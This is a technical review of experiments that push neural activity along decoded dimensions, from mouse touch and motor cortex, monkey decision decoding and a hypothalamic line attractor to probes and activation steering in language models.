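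The more neurons the laser activated, the more often the mouse reported the opposite side's whiskers, with a correlation of 0.30 across the 104 combinations of session and group. The correlation was 0.33 when the researchers compared the two groups within each session, so differences between mice or days are an unlikely explanation. Activating few neurons seemed to shift choices slightly the other way, which is how the average effect could be near zero despite the correlation.

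Gauld and colleagues traced the relationship to "non-coding" neurons, which had no visible role in the task. The number of these neurons activated predicted the bias, while the numbers of activated neurons preferring either side did not. They propose that touch normally suppresses these silent neurons and that stimulation recruits them. But tuned neurons were scarce in both groups, so their numbers could not vary much, and the regression had little chance of detecting any effect they had. In addition, the number of activated neurons varied with how many cells near each target responded to the laser, so the experimenters didn't set it directly.

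As in V1, stimulation also suppressed neurons it didn't target, reducing their touch responses by 19% on average.

Most of these results would fit a readout in which the brain adds up all the activity in each hemisphere's touch cortex and compares the two totals. Every neuron would then have a positive weight in r, whatever its tuning. In the texture task, smooth and rough sandpaper touch the same whiskers, so this readout would barely distinguish the two ensembles, which would explain why exciting one or the other made no difference. The improvement from exciting decision neurons in 2022 counts against this idea, unless any extra activity would have helped.

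The readout may also differ between tasks. Waiblinger, Reedy and Stanley (2026), in *An adaptive and flexible role for primary sensory cortex*, argue that the role of this cortex changes with context. Choice signals do seem to vary. Gauld and colleagues found no more choice-predicting neurons than expected by chance, whereas Buetfering and colleagues found a distinct population of such neurons.

### Too few cells, too late, or not read out

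Zhang and colleagues' system could target fewer than 50 neurons at once. Stimulating that many in this cortex can be enough to affect behavior. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020), Dalgleish and colleagues trained mice to detect the laser. The mice needed about 14 active neurons to do so, and their performance leveled off at about 37. Changing a texture judgment could require many more.

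Timing is at least as plausible an explanation. The laser fired after the mouse had felt the sandpaper for more than one and a half seconds. In Gauld and colleagues' task, touch cortex affected the choice only within about 100 milliseconds of a brief whisker movement. A mouse keeps getting information from sandpaper, so touch cortex should affect the choice for longer, but the mouse could still have decided well before the tone. *A transthalamic pathway crucial for perception* (2024) found that the projection from touch cortex to a part of the thalamus matters for texture discrimination mainly while the animal samples the texture. The laser did fire during sampling, but near its end.

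Another area may also have represented the decision by then. Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, had mice detect touches on one side. Silencing touch cortex on the side opposite the stimulus made the mice report fewer touches. Silencing it on the same side made them report more, even when there was no touch. Both effects were changes in bias, not sensitivity, and both disappeared after the researchers destroyed the superior colliculus. When they silenced touch cortex, choice signals there fell to chance but stayed strong in the colliculus. If the texture task works similarly, moving a few cortical neurons may leave the colliculus's choice signal almost unchanged.

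The texture experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities from a choice axis that downstream areas do not use. The data rule out a complete failure of the laser and make a large average effect of these ensembles on choice at this moment unlikely. To go further, the researchers would need a stimulus known to work in the same mice. They could, for example, excite the whole area at the same moment in the trial. If that changed choices, the timing would be adequate, and they could compare the effects of exciting equal numbers of decision neurons, stimulus neurons and randomly chosen neurons. A null result for the decision neurons alone would be good evidence that the brain does not use the choice axis.

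Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that stimulation can follow a decoder in real time. They did not set out to show that the axis has no effect on choice, and they suggest using the method in areas with clearer choice signals.

### Changing the stimulus at a chosen moment in the decision

Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, had such areas to work with. They recorded from the premotor and primary motor cortex of two monkeys through 192 electrodes while the monkeys judged moving dots and answered by reaching. A linear decoder updated its estimate of the decision every 10 milliseconds. Its output, which they call the decision variable or DV, is in units of log odds, so the predicted probability of a rightward choice is

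P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−DV)

A DV of 3 means a 95% chance of choosing right, and a DV of −3 means a 95% chance of choosing left.

To test the estimate, Peixoto and colleagues stopped the dots as soon as the DV reached a preset value, which made the monkey answer at once. Across 5,876 trials, the share of choices that matched the prediction was on average within 2 percentage points of the share given by the formula. The momentary DV also contained information about the choice that the stimulus did not. The dots alone predicted 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's. Adding the average DV for that motion strength and time raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and adding the DV from the individual trial raised it by more than 10 points beyond that.

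The decoder could detect apparent changes of mind, although nobody had trained it on them. The researchers stopped the dots when the DV switched sign and kept the new sign, which happened on 2,712 trials. These switches were more common with weak motion and early in the trial, and they more often corrected an error than caused one. Behavioral studies had found the same patterns.

The researchers then perturbed the decision by changing the dots instead of the neurons. When the DV reached a value between 1 and 4 in either direction, the display added a 200-millisecond pulse of weak extra motion, randomly to the left or right. The pulse raised coherence by 2% for one monkey and 4.5% for the other. Across more than 39,000 pulse trials, it slightly but significantly shifted both the DV and the choices toward the pulse's direction. The texture experiment had only about 1,300 boosted trials, so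 an effect this small could easily have gone undetected there.

The pulses had less effect when the DV was already far from zero, even after the researchers accounted for how long the monkey had been watching. They also had less effect later in the trial at a given DV. These results suggest that the monkey commits to a choice once the evidence reaches a bound, and that the bound moves closer to zero over time.

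If mice commit to a texture in a similar way, a late boost triggered by a predicted error would often arrive after the decision. The texture experiment compared the decoder's output with a threshold but did not establish how likely an error was at each output value. With a calibrated decoder, the laser could fire only while the two choices were still about equally likely, when a small push would be most likely to change the decision.

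Changing the stimulus avoids the problem of unnatural activity, because the extra motion reaches the brain through the eyes. But it also meant that Peixoto and colleagues could not tell where the effect arose. The pulse changed activity in visual areas, in motor cortex and probably in many places between them, so the DV and the choice could have shifted together even if the recorded neurons had no influence on the choice. Their experiment shows that the decoder tracks the decision, but it doesn't measure r·p for motor cortex.

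That would mean exciting or suppressing motor cortex neurons at a chosen DV, and suitable tools are beginning to appear. *A Bidirectional Neural Interface With Direct On-Device Neuromorphic Decoding for Closed-Loop Optogenetics* (2026) describes a wireless device that fires a 300-millisecond light pulse whenever decoded population activity crosses a threshold. A group at King's College London aims to steer activity across much of the upper surface of the mouse cortex while accounting for the connections between areas (*A Framework for Closed-Loop All-Optical Control of Cortex-Wide Neural Dynamics*, 2026).

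## Motor cortex before a decision: the choice axis and the weakly tuned dimensions that feed it

Shifting the output of a choice decoder in mouse touch cortex did not change the mice's choices, possibly because another area had already determined them. The anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a frontal area that prepares a mouse to lick left or right, is a better place to test this because mice need it for the choice and its activity predicts the lick in advance. Exciting fewer than ten ALM neurons can bias licking seconds later. But in models fitted to ALM recordings, an early push along the choice axis mostly fades, while an equally large push along a dimension that barely distinguishes left from right can grow until it reverses the choice.

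### Remembering which way to lick

In the delayed licking task, a mouse gets a brief cue, waits, and licks one of two spouts after a second signal, the go cue. In the largest set of recordings discussed here, the first cue was a high or low tone and the wait lasted 1.2 seconds. During the wait, the mouse has to remember either the tone or the lick it is planning.

*Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* (2020), a review, explains why researchers concentrate on ALM. Silencing it makes mice worse at the task whether the cue is a sound or a touch. Silencing it in one hemisphere during the delay biases the mouse toward licking on the same side. ALM also carries a clear choice signal. In *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* (2023), which used a touch cue, 336 of 2,468 recorded ALM neurons followed the cue on both correct and error trials.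 Another 464 followed the direction of the upcoming lick, and their activity ramped up before the mouse responded.

In *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) fitted three axes to ALM activity and made them orthogonal: a "sample" axis from the period when the tone played, a choice axis from the last 600 milliseconds of the delay, and a "response" axis from the first 350 milliseconds after the go cue. Together these axes captured only about 20% of the variance. Directions orthogonal to all three are residual dimensions, which many analyses discard.

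Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues pooled neurons from many sessions and averaged over trials, so they had no measure of the noise that most pairs of neurons share. Unlike the decoder axis in the earlier two-neuron example, their choice axis should therefore lie close to the encoding direction, without weights that only cancel noise. If pushing activity along this axis fails, noise cancellation is probably not the reason.

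ALM's anatomy suggests another possible reason. Some of its neurons project only to other parts of the cortex, while others, the pyramidal tract neurons, send signals toward the brainstem. According to the 2020 review, the neurons that project within the cortex prepare the movement, and the pyramidal tract neurons convert that preparation into motor output. A choice axis fitted to all ALM neurons mixes the two kinds, although they may affect the lick at different times.

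### Stimulating fewer than ten neurons

In 2021, Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann measured the selectivity of ALM neurons for the two responses, then used two-photon stimulation to excite groups of fewer than ten of them. Nearby neurons responded too, mostly within about 100 micrometers, and neurons with similar selectivity were more likely to affect each other. The extra activity lasted for seconds, far longer than the stimulation.

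The stimulation also biased the mice's licking, even though it came seconds before the response. This effect is surprisingly large for so few cells, because in touch cortex mice had needed more active neurons than that just to detect the laser.

In 2021, Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann reported that the selectivity of the stimulated neurons predicted the bias. This would be true if exciting "left" neurons reliably produced more left licks, which is the natural reading and matches MT, but also if it reliably produced more right licks. Two years later, Daie, Fontolan and colleagues listed the experiment among several that had produced "paradoxical responses", and proposed an explanation in which many neurons work against their own preference.

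### A small signal that grows

The preprint *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding* (2023) estimates from ALM recordings how much one extra unit of neural activity would change the mouse's choice. The choice signal seemed to pass through a sequence of directions in population space and grow along the way. Activity along the early directions differed little between left and right trials, but a small change there had a large predicted effect on the choice. Changes along the late directions had little predicted effect, even though activity there differed greatly between the two kinds of trial.

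A neuron's selectivity correlated only weakly with its estimated influence. Many neurons that fired more before one choice were predicted to bias the mouse toward the other.

This kind of estimate can be wrong because early activity may predict later activity without causing it. Input from another area could drive first the early directions and then the late ones. The stimulation data from 2021 are therefore the most important evidence. Daie, Fontolan and colleagues report that activity along the early directions triggered activity along the later ones in sequence and biased behavior in a predictable way. An outside input can't explain this, because the experimenters chose when to start the sequence.

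The evidence has had little independent testing. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues still cited the 2023 work as a preprint in November 2025, and Daie and Svoboda are both authors on the 2021, 2023 and 2025 papers.

### How a push can grow before it fades

The mathematical name for this mechanism is non-normal amplification. Two equations are enough to show it. Let c be the activity along the choice axis and u the activity along one residual dimension, both measured relative to their usual course:

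dc/dt = −c + 10u

du/dt = −u

Each quantity decays by itself, and u also drives c. The influence runs one way, since c has no effect on u. Time is in units of the decay time constant, the time in which an undriven quantity falls to 37% of its starting value. If a push sets the starting values to c₀ and u₀, the solution is

c(t) = (c₀ + 10u₀t) e^−t

u(t) = u₀ e^−t

After one time constant, a unit push on c has left 0.37 in c, while a unit push on u has produced 3.68 in c. The comparison depends on how long before the decision the push arrives:

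| Time constants from push to decision | Effect on c of a unit push on c | Effect on c of a unit push on u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.68 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

At the moment of decision, only a perturbation along the choice axis, c, affects the choice. Earlier, perturbing a weakly tuned dimension, u, is more effective than perturbing c, because the change in u has time to feed into c.

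The formula r·p from the start of this report covers this case if p is the push as it stands when the brain reads the activity. Let G be the matrix that carries a push forward to that moment. Then

change in behavior = r·(Gp) = (Gᵀr)·p

If the brain reads only c, the readout direction is r = (1, 0). For a push one time constant earlier, the effective readout is Gᵀr = (0.37, 3.68), which is 84 degrees away from the choice axis. An experimenter who pushes along the choice axis that early will therefore find little effect, even though the brain reads that axis.

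A decoder's weights do not show that activity in the weakly tuned dimension, u, drives activity along the choice axis, c. Suppose u starts at 0.1 on left trials and −0.1 on right trials, and c starts at zero on both. After one time constant, c is 0.37 on left trials and −0.37 on right trials, while u has shrunk to about 0.04 and −0.04. If noise is equal in the two dimensions, the best decoder gives c ten times as much weight as u.

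The same numbers show how a neuron can work against its preference. Take a neuron that contributes to the choice axis with a weight of 0.9 and to the residual dimension with a weight of −0.2. At one time constant it fires more on left trials, because the difference in c is so much larger than the difference in u. Exciting it by one unit at the start adds 0.9 to c and takes 0.2 from u. By the time of the decision, the change in c is

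0.9 × 0.368 − 0.2 × 3.68 = −0.40

So this "left" neuron pushes the mouse toward a right lick. An experimenter who stimulated it and saw more right licks might suspect the laser had hit the wrong cells.

"Non-normal" describes the matrix of interactions. A normal matrix A satisfies AAᵀ = AᵀA, and its eigenvectors (the patterns of activity that keep their shape as they grow or fade) are at right angles. The eigenvalues, which are the growth rates of these patterns, are then enough to show whether activity can grow. If every pattern in such a linear system decays, every push shrinks from the start. In the example, both eigenvalues are −1, but a push on u produces a response that reaches nearly four times the size of the push before dying away.

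### A network fitted to 7,884 neurons

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues looked for interactions of this kind in recordings of 7,884 ALM neurons from 28 mice. They gave each recorded neuron a counterpart in an artificial recurrent network, and trained the network to reproduce the neurons' average activity on correct left and right trials. Its equation is

τ dx/dt = −x + φ(UAUᵀx + input)

Here x is the population activity vector, τ is 40 milliseconds, and φ keeps each neuron's firing rate between zero and a maximum. The columns of U are the sample, choice and response axes plus a set of residual dimensions. Uᵀx is the activity along each of these dimensions, and the matrix A determines how they drive one another. The number 10 in the two-equation example would be one entry of A.

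The three task axes did not seem to be enough to model the recordings. A network restricted to three dimensions could explain nearly 90% of the variance in the average activity, but its axes were about 80 degrees away from the ones measured in the data. Adding residual dimensions raised the explained variance only to 97% but brought the axes much closer to the measured ones. Networks with 10 to 12 dimensions gave the smallest errors on held-out trials, and most of the analysis uses a network with ten, made up of the three task axes and seven residual dimensions.

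The researchers then pushed the network along one dimension at a time, for 100 milliseconds, at various times during the delay. After an early push along the choice axis, the activity drifted back to its original path. Pushes of comparable strength along a few of the residual dimensions sent it to the other outcome. The choice axis became more sensitive toward the end of the delay, much as c does in the table.

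Each of these influential residual dimensions accounted for only 1 to 4% of the variance. Some were recognizable, with one resembling the average activity across both trial types and others resembling the ramping that precedes any lick. Raising a network's overall activity is a fairly ordinary perturbation, but its effect here apparently depended on which choice the activity already favored.

An experimenter can stimulate neurons but not a dimension directly, so Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues also changed the input to small groups of neurons early in the delay. When they targeted the 20 to 30 neurons with the largest weights on an influential residual dimension, left and right trials no longer separated along the choice axis. When they targeted the neurons with the largest choice weights, the separation shrank while the input was changed and then recovered. The residual neurons would have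 been easy to overlook in a recording, because they fired about 4 spikes per second and their rates differed by only 0.3 between left and right trials. The choice neurons fired 14 spikes per second, with a difference of 15.

The interactions in the fitted networks were strongly non-normal. The researchers measured this with the Henrici index,

√(‖A‖² − Σ|λ|²) / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and the λ are its eigenvalues. The index is 0 for a normal matrix and can reach 1. In the two-equation example, leaving out the decay terms, A has a single nonzero entry and both its eigenvalues are zero, so the index is 1. The fitted networks averaged 0.78. At that value, the eigenvalues account for only about 39% of the total squared strength of the interactions.

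### Two resting places

Amplification alone can't explain how a push early in the delay changes a lick more than a second later, so some other mechanism has to maintain the effect. In the two-equation example, the response has nearly vanished after ten time constants, but a 1.2-second delay lasts 30 of the network's 40-millisecond time constants.

The fitted network has two attractors, which are patterns of activity to which it returns after a small disturbance. When the researchers withheld the go cue, the network settled into one pattern for left and another for right. After a push along the choice axis, the activity returns to the pattern it started in. The network amplifies a push along an influential residual dimension, which can carry the activity across the boundary between the two attractors. The activity then stays in the other pattern after the amplification has died away.

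Recordings from mice support this part of the account. On some trials the go cue came 1.8 seconds after the tone instead of 1.2, and the average activity of 2,529 ALM neurons along the choice axis had already leveled off by 1.2 seconds. Earlier, in 2019, Inagaki, Fontolan, Romani and Svoboda disturbed ALM with light during the delay. The activity usually returned to the end point it had been heading for, but occasionally it switched to the other one, and the mouse then licked the wrong spout.

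Amplifying dimensions may be common in tasks where an animal must remember something for a predictable time. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, found that activity in prefrontal cortex quickly left the most amplifying directions and only later entered the persistent ones. Their model networks did not fully reproduce this, and they think this may be because real circuits have stronger feedforward connections. In ALM, experiments with unpredictable delays have mostly found attractor-like activity, and Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues suggest that the balance between amplification and stability may depend on the task.

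### The model's choices are positions on the choice axis

The researchers applied these 2025 perturbations to a model rather than to mice, so there were no licks to observe. They instead defined a changed choice by where the activity ended on the choice axis. A push on a left trial counted as a flip if the activity ended near the usual end point of right trials, within a quarter of the distance between the left and right end points.

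Scoring the model's choice by its final position on the choice axis is a reasonable stand-in for behavior, since the mice in the 2019 experiment made errors after their activity switched end points. The model experiment shows that the network undoes early pushes along this axis, which the start of this report describes as a circuit that recovers. It can't show that the brain ignores the axis, because the scoring assumes that the final position on it determines the lick, which makes the choice axis the readout direction r in the model.

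In Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues' model, pushes along the choice axis flipped choices late in the delay. Their claim that choice-selective neurons "reflect the upcoming decision but do not control it" is therefore too strong. It would be more accurate to say that these neurons have little control early on and gain it as the response approaches.

A flip is also a coarse measure. The equations fitted to average activity contain no noise, so a push either carries the network over the ridge or has no lasting effect. In a mouse, noise brings some trials close to the ridge, and a push too weak to flip the average trial could still flip those. A push that biases a mouse's choices by a few percentage points could therefore cause no flips in the model. This may partly reconcile the model with the 2021 experiment, in which the selectivity of a few stimulated neurons predicted a bias.

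Random perturbations orthogonal to all ten dimensions did not change the network's choice, and Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues take this as evidence that the ten are the causal axes of the dynamics. This control is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's equation nearly guarantees the result. The connections UAUᵀ transmit only activity along those ten dimensions, so a perturbation outside them has almost no route to the rest of the network, whereas in a real brain it might have many.

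### Pushing beyond the data

A more serious problem is that the main network learned from two average paths through population space, one for left trials and one for right. The data constrain how activity moves along those paths, but a push takes it off them, where the recordings provide much less evidence of what ALM would do. The researchers got similar results from networks with different random starting points, with 9 to 13 dimensions, and from either hemisphere. This rules out a fluke of training, but all these networks have the same form and learned from the same kind of averages.

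To get closer to natural variation, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted another network to single trials from a session with 102 simultaneously recorded neurons. They kept the connections the same on every trial and explained the differences between trials by a small constant input to each dimension. A decoder using these inputs distinguished correct trials from errors with 91% accuracy for one type of trial and 93% for the other. The inputs needed a residual component to turn correct trials into errors. Inputs of the same total strength that were confined to the three task axes did not reliably produce errors.

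This makes it more plausible that residual activity contributes to real mistakes. However, the researchers fitted each trial's input to activity from the whole trial, including the period after the go cue. The input could therefore contain traces of the lick itself, and the decoder's accuracy does not show that the errors were predictable in advance. A single session with about 100 neurons is also limited evidence for a general claim about ALM.

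The model also treats each hemisphere separately. In mice, the intact hemisphere can compensate for a silenced one, but not after experimenters cut the connections between them. A network fitted to one hemisphere can reproduce this compensation only through connections within that hemisphere, so the local choice axis may look more robust than it is.

Other brain regions raise a similar problem. When the researchers added 1,932 neurons from the motor thalamus, which exchanges signals with ALM, pushes along the thalamic choice axis again had little effect, while pushes along some thalamic residual dimensions disrupted the choice signal in ALM. Some of the apparent residual influence within ALM could therefore be part of a loop through the thalamus. The superior colliculus, which the model omits, can also raise or lower choice activity in ALM, according to the title of the 2023 study.

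### What stimulation in real motor cortex adds

Experiments in monkeys provide some of the direct perturbation evidence that the ALM model lacks. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) stimulated motor cortex with light and electric current during reaching, and fitted models of excitatory and inhibitory neurons to the results. They also found that the circuit can strongly amplify some patterns of activity. But the dimensions used by reaching activity were oriented so that this amplification had little effect on them. Those dimensions also had a privileged causal relationship with the movement.

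The number of dimensions in the monkeys' reaching activity helps reconcile this with the ALM model, in which amplification of weakly tuned activity decides the outcome. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues estimate 15 to 25 dimensions, far more than one choice axis, so the activity probably includes many that a decoder would treat as residual. The tasks also differ in that disturbances should affect a reach as little as possible, while a faint memory of a tone has to grow into a definite plan to lick.

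Neither study compares a choice axis with residual dimensions in the same animal. In ALM, that would require two groups of neurons of equal size, one selected by weights on the choice axis and the other by weights on an influential residual dimension. The experimenters would excite each group early in the delay on some trials and just before the go cue on others, and count the licks to each side. Under the model, the residual group should have more effect early, and the choice group should gain influence later. If the choice group were equally effective at both times, the model's account of how activity recovers would be wrong.

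Group size should not be an obstacle, since holographic stimulation already reaches 20 to 30 neurons at once. Finding the neurons to stimulate is harder. The groups in the model came from more than 3,600 neurons in a hemisphere, pooled over many sessions, whereas a microscope can image only a few hundred at a time. The activity of these neurons also barely differs between left and right choices, so researchers would have to estimate their weights from how they influence other neurons, which takes many trials or a separate mapping experiment.

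Such mapping has begun. *Neuronal connectivity linking movement planning and execution in premotor cortex*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes exciting single ALM neurons and recording the effect on their neighbors. Preliminary results suggest that the influence between planning and execution neurons is asymmetric. The two-equation example requires one-way influence, but planning and execution neurons are not the same as residual and choice dimensions.

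### A dimension that keeps what it is given

In the hypothalamus, a deep brain structure that regulates drives such as hunger and aggression, experimenters have found a decodable dimension that behaves in the opposite way. When Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) pushed activity along it in living mice, the change in activity persisted (*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*).

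The researchers studied a group of hypothalamic neurons that earlier experiments had linked to aggression. A mouse cannot fight while its head is fixed under the microscope, but these neurons are also active when it watches others fight. The researchers therefore recorded the neurons while a mouse watched an aggressive male attack an intruder. They then fitted a model with two nearly orthogonal dimensions. Activity along one, the integration dimension, built up during the encounter and faded slowly, while activity along the other rose and fell quickly when an intruder entered.

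In freely moving mice, activity along the integration dimension could be used to decode both the attacks a mouse watched and those it carried out. A decoder fitted to this dimension would therefore appear to measure something like an aggressive state.

After removing the other mice, Vinograd and colleagues excited the five neurons with the largest weights on one dimension, in two-second bursts 20 seconds apart. They replaced neurons that did not respond to the laser with others that did. In eight mice, each burst to the integration neurons raised activity along their dimension, and the activity did not return to its starting level before the next burst. It accumulated over three bursts and then leveled off. In seven mice, each burst to neurons of the fast dimension caused a brief response that faded. Exciting neurons with no weight on either dimension did not move activity along either one.

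Other integration neurons more than 50 micrometers from any stimulated cell also accumulated persistent activity, so stray light and slow recovery in the stimulated cells are unlikely to explain the persistence. When the researchers moved the activity along the integration dimension and then excited the fast neurons, the activity returned to the new position, not the original one.

A line attractor has a continuous line of stable states, so activity pushed along the line should stay where it lands, while activity pushed off the line should return to it. The network fitted to ALM instead has two separate stable states, and activity pushed along the choice axis returns to the nearest one. Both circuits can hold a signal steady for a long time, so an experimenter cannot tell from the steadiness of a decoded signal whether a push along it will last.

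Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues chose their axis because it separated left from right trials, while Vinograd and colleagues chose theirs because activity along it changed slowly. Slow activity can come from elsewhere, for instance from another area that keeps sending a slowly changing input, and then the effect of a brief stimulation inside the hypothalamus would fade at once. Recording only part of a circuit can also make a fitted model show a line attractor that does not exist, as Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues point out. The effect of the stimulation persisted, which counts against both possibilities. Across the eight mice, the strength of the connections between integration neurons also accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly activity had faded while the mice watched the fights.

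The experiment did not test whether the push made the mice more aggressive. Vinograd and colleagues saw no overt change in behavior when they perturbed either group of neurons. In the terms used for the other experiments, they measured a lasting change in the decoder's output, w·p, but had no good way to measure r·p. The lack of behavioral change is weak evidence that the dimension does not affect behavior, because the mice were head-fixed, so they could not attack, and had no target.

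Earlier work gives some reason to expect an effect, since reactivating hypothalamic neurons that had been active while a mouse watched aggression could make the mouse aggressive. But those experiments recorded relatively few neurons, and these might not have been the ones that form the line attractor. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to stimulate integration neurons in a mouse that is free to attack, or train head-fixed mice to make some other response that reliably follows their readiness to fight.

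## The same test in language models: probes and activation steering

In the hypothalamus, experimenters pushed activity along a decoded dimension and saw the change persist, but they could measure little behavior because the mouse was head-fixed. In language models, researchers can always measure the effect. They add a vector to the model's internal activity, rerun the same prompt, and compare the probabilities of every possible next word. But the vector that best detects a concept is often a poor choice for changing the output, and some signals that a probe can easily decode barely affect the output.

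### Adding a vector to a layer

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The list for one token at one layer, h, is the counterpart of the population activity vector.

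Activation steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

while the model runs. Here v is a direction, usually scaled to length 1, and α sets the size and sign of the push. The remaining layers compute the output from h′. The push p is therefore exactly αv, and lowering some entries is as easy as raising others.

Subramani and colleagues added vectors to a language model's activations in 2022. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues built a steering vector in 2023 by subtracting the activations for two opposing prompts, and in 2024 Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many examples to get a more stable direction. This average is an encoding direction, d. Other researchers steer with a probe's weights, which form a decoder axis, w.

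A large push in any direction can disrupt a model, so experimenters usually run controls that apply an equally large push along a random vector or one orthogonal to v. These two controls test almost the same thing, because a random vector in several thousand dimensions is nearly orthogonal to v. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that if the model always picks the most probable token, any difference between outputs comes from α alone. Experimenters can therefore check the procedure by confirming that a run with α = 0 reproduces the original output.

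In a language model, the covariance matrix Σ describes how h varies between different texts in the same condition, such as true statements about geography and true statements about food. For neurons, Σ describes how responses vary between identical trials, but a model computes the same h whenever it processes the same text. A probe that cancels noise in a model is therefore subtracting variation between texts.

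### Switching the output language

A probe can easily detect which language a model is processing. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tests whether the same information controls the language the model writes. Srivastav collected activations for thousands of sentences in two languages, found the main directions along which the activations varied, and chose the one that best separated the languages. The resulting axis is therefore neither a fitted probe nor exactly the difference between the two languages' mean activations.

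Srivastav steered a 2-billion-parameter model toward Chinese at layer 18 of 24 while it answered English prompts. The shift was five times the average gap between the two languages along the axis. Chinese characters made up 99.4% of the output, compared with 2.7% after a random shift of the same size. Steering toward English reduced the share of Chinese to 0.1%, while a random shift left it at 86.6%. Steering also worked in larger models from four families, though the best layers differed.

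Stronger steering was not always better. On 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because more answers were in the wrong format. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers, a failure that measuring only the language would have missed.

Srivastav also removed the language signal by setting each activation's position on the axis to the average over both languages. In early and middle layers, this barely changed the output of a model that was writing Chinese. At layer 24, the last one, it cut the share of Chinese from 89% to 17.6%. As in LIP, pushing a signal can change behavior in places where removing it does little, presumably because later layers of the model can recompute the language from the rest of the prompt.

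### The best probe is not the best push

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared w, d and a range of directions between them in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix and w_λ has length 1. At λ = 0, this is Fisher's discriminant, Σ⁻¹d. As λ grows, the correction for covariance matters less and the direction turns toward d.

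The earlier two-neuron example shows what to expect. Let τ be the average variance per neuron, which is 1.1 there:

| λ | Direction | Trials classified correctly | Change in behavior per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.1, −1) | 99% | 0.74 |
| τ | (2.2, −1) | 94% | 0.91 |
| 10τ | (12.1, −1) | 85% | 1.00 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 83% | 1.00 |

In that example, the decoder becomes less accurate as the push becomes more effective, because behavior depends only on neuron 1. In a language model, nobody knows in advance whether the readout direction r is that close to d.

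Sadeghi and Becker tested two concepts. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how much a push shifted the model from the most probable false answer toward the true one. For sentiment, they used restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp and measured how much a push shifted the model's next-word predictions from negative words toward positive ones.

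One direction could seem better than another only because it disturbs the model more, even if both vectors have the same length. To control for this, they measured how much pushing along each direction changed the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, then compared the directions at strengths that caused the same small change.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ. Probes there scored a random text with the concept above a random text without it 96 to 98% of the time. Using d as the probe lowered this to between 60 and 89%. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to d. When the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was closer to d than the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This pattern is very consistent,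 although layers of one model are not independent tests, and the rule the researchers had fixed in advance would also have counted ties.

For truthfulness, the probe at λ = τ changed the answers only 21 to 64% as much as d did. Much of this gap follows from geometry, because if r points along d, a push changes the answers only to the extent that it also points along d. The directions at the probe end of the family had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with d, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along d. Predictions based on this reasoning correlated with the measured steering curves at 0.91 or higher in every case.

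Sadeghi and Becker support their argument with Haufe and colleagues' method for converting a probe's weights back into d, but that method does not reveal r. The close match between d and r is an empirical finding about these models. It may arise because d is the average change that occurs when a text really has the concept, so the later layers learned during training to respond to it.

The match also has exceptions. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than d, so some of the push orthogonal to d was useful. Part of this advantage arose because the probe had processed the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24. When both used the same texts, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. In Srivastav's experiments, his axis switched the language about twice as often as a mean difference applied with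 equal force.

A probe's weights can still work as a steering vector if r has some component along them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, steered a 7-billion-parameter model along the weights of a truthfulness probe. The error rate on 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions fell from 61% with the strongest negative push to 52% with the strongest positive one. Steering along random and orthogonal directions changed it by less than 1 percentage point. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that steering along a mean difference might have had a larger effect.

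Probing and steering also gave different results when transferred between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, using neutral text. A probe carried across this map kept 81 to 91% of its above-chance performance, while d kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect, a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Some of the loss may come from the map, which fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text.

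### Calculating what the later layers use

Researchers can't read r from brain recordings, but they can calculate it in a language model. Every layer is a known function, so standard software can compute how much each output score changes for a tiny change in each entry of h. Let J be the matrix of these derivatives. Like the matrix G for motor cortex, J maps a push to its effect at the stage where it influences behavior.

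Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used J to explain why the same vector works in one sentence and fails in another. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens that convey it. Let c be a list with 1 for each of these tokens and 0 for all others. For a small push v, the change in expression is

SD(Jv) × SD(c) × correlation(c, Jv)

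where SD is the standard deviation, and all three factors weight each token by its current probability.

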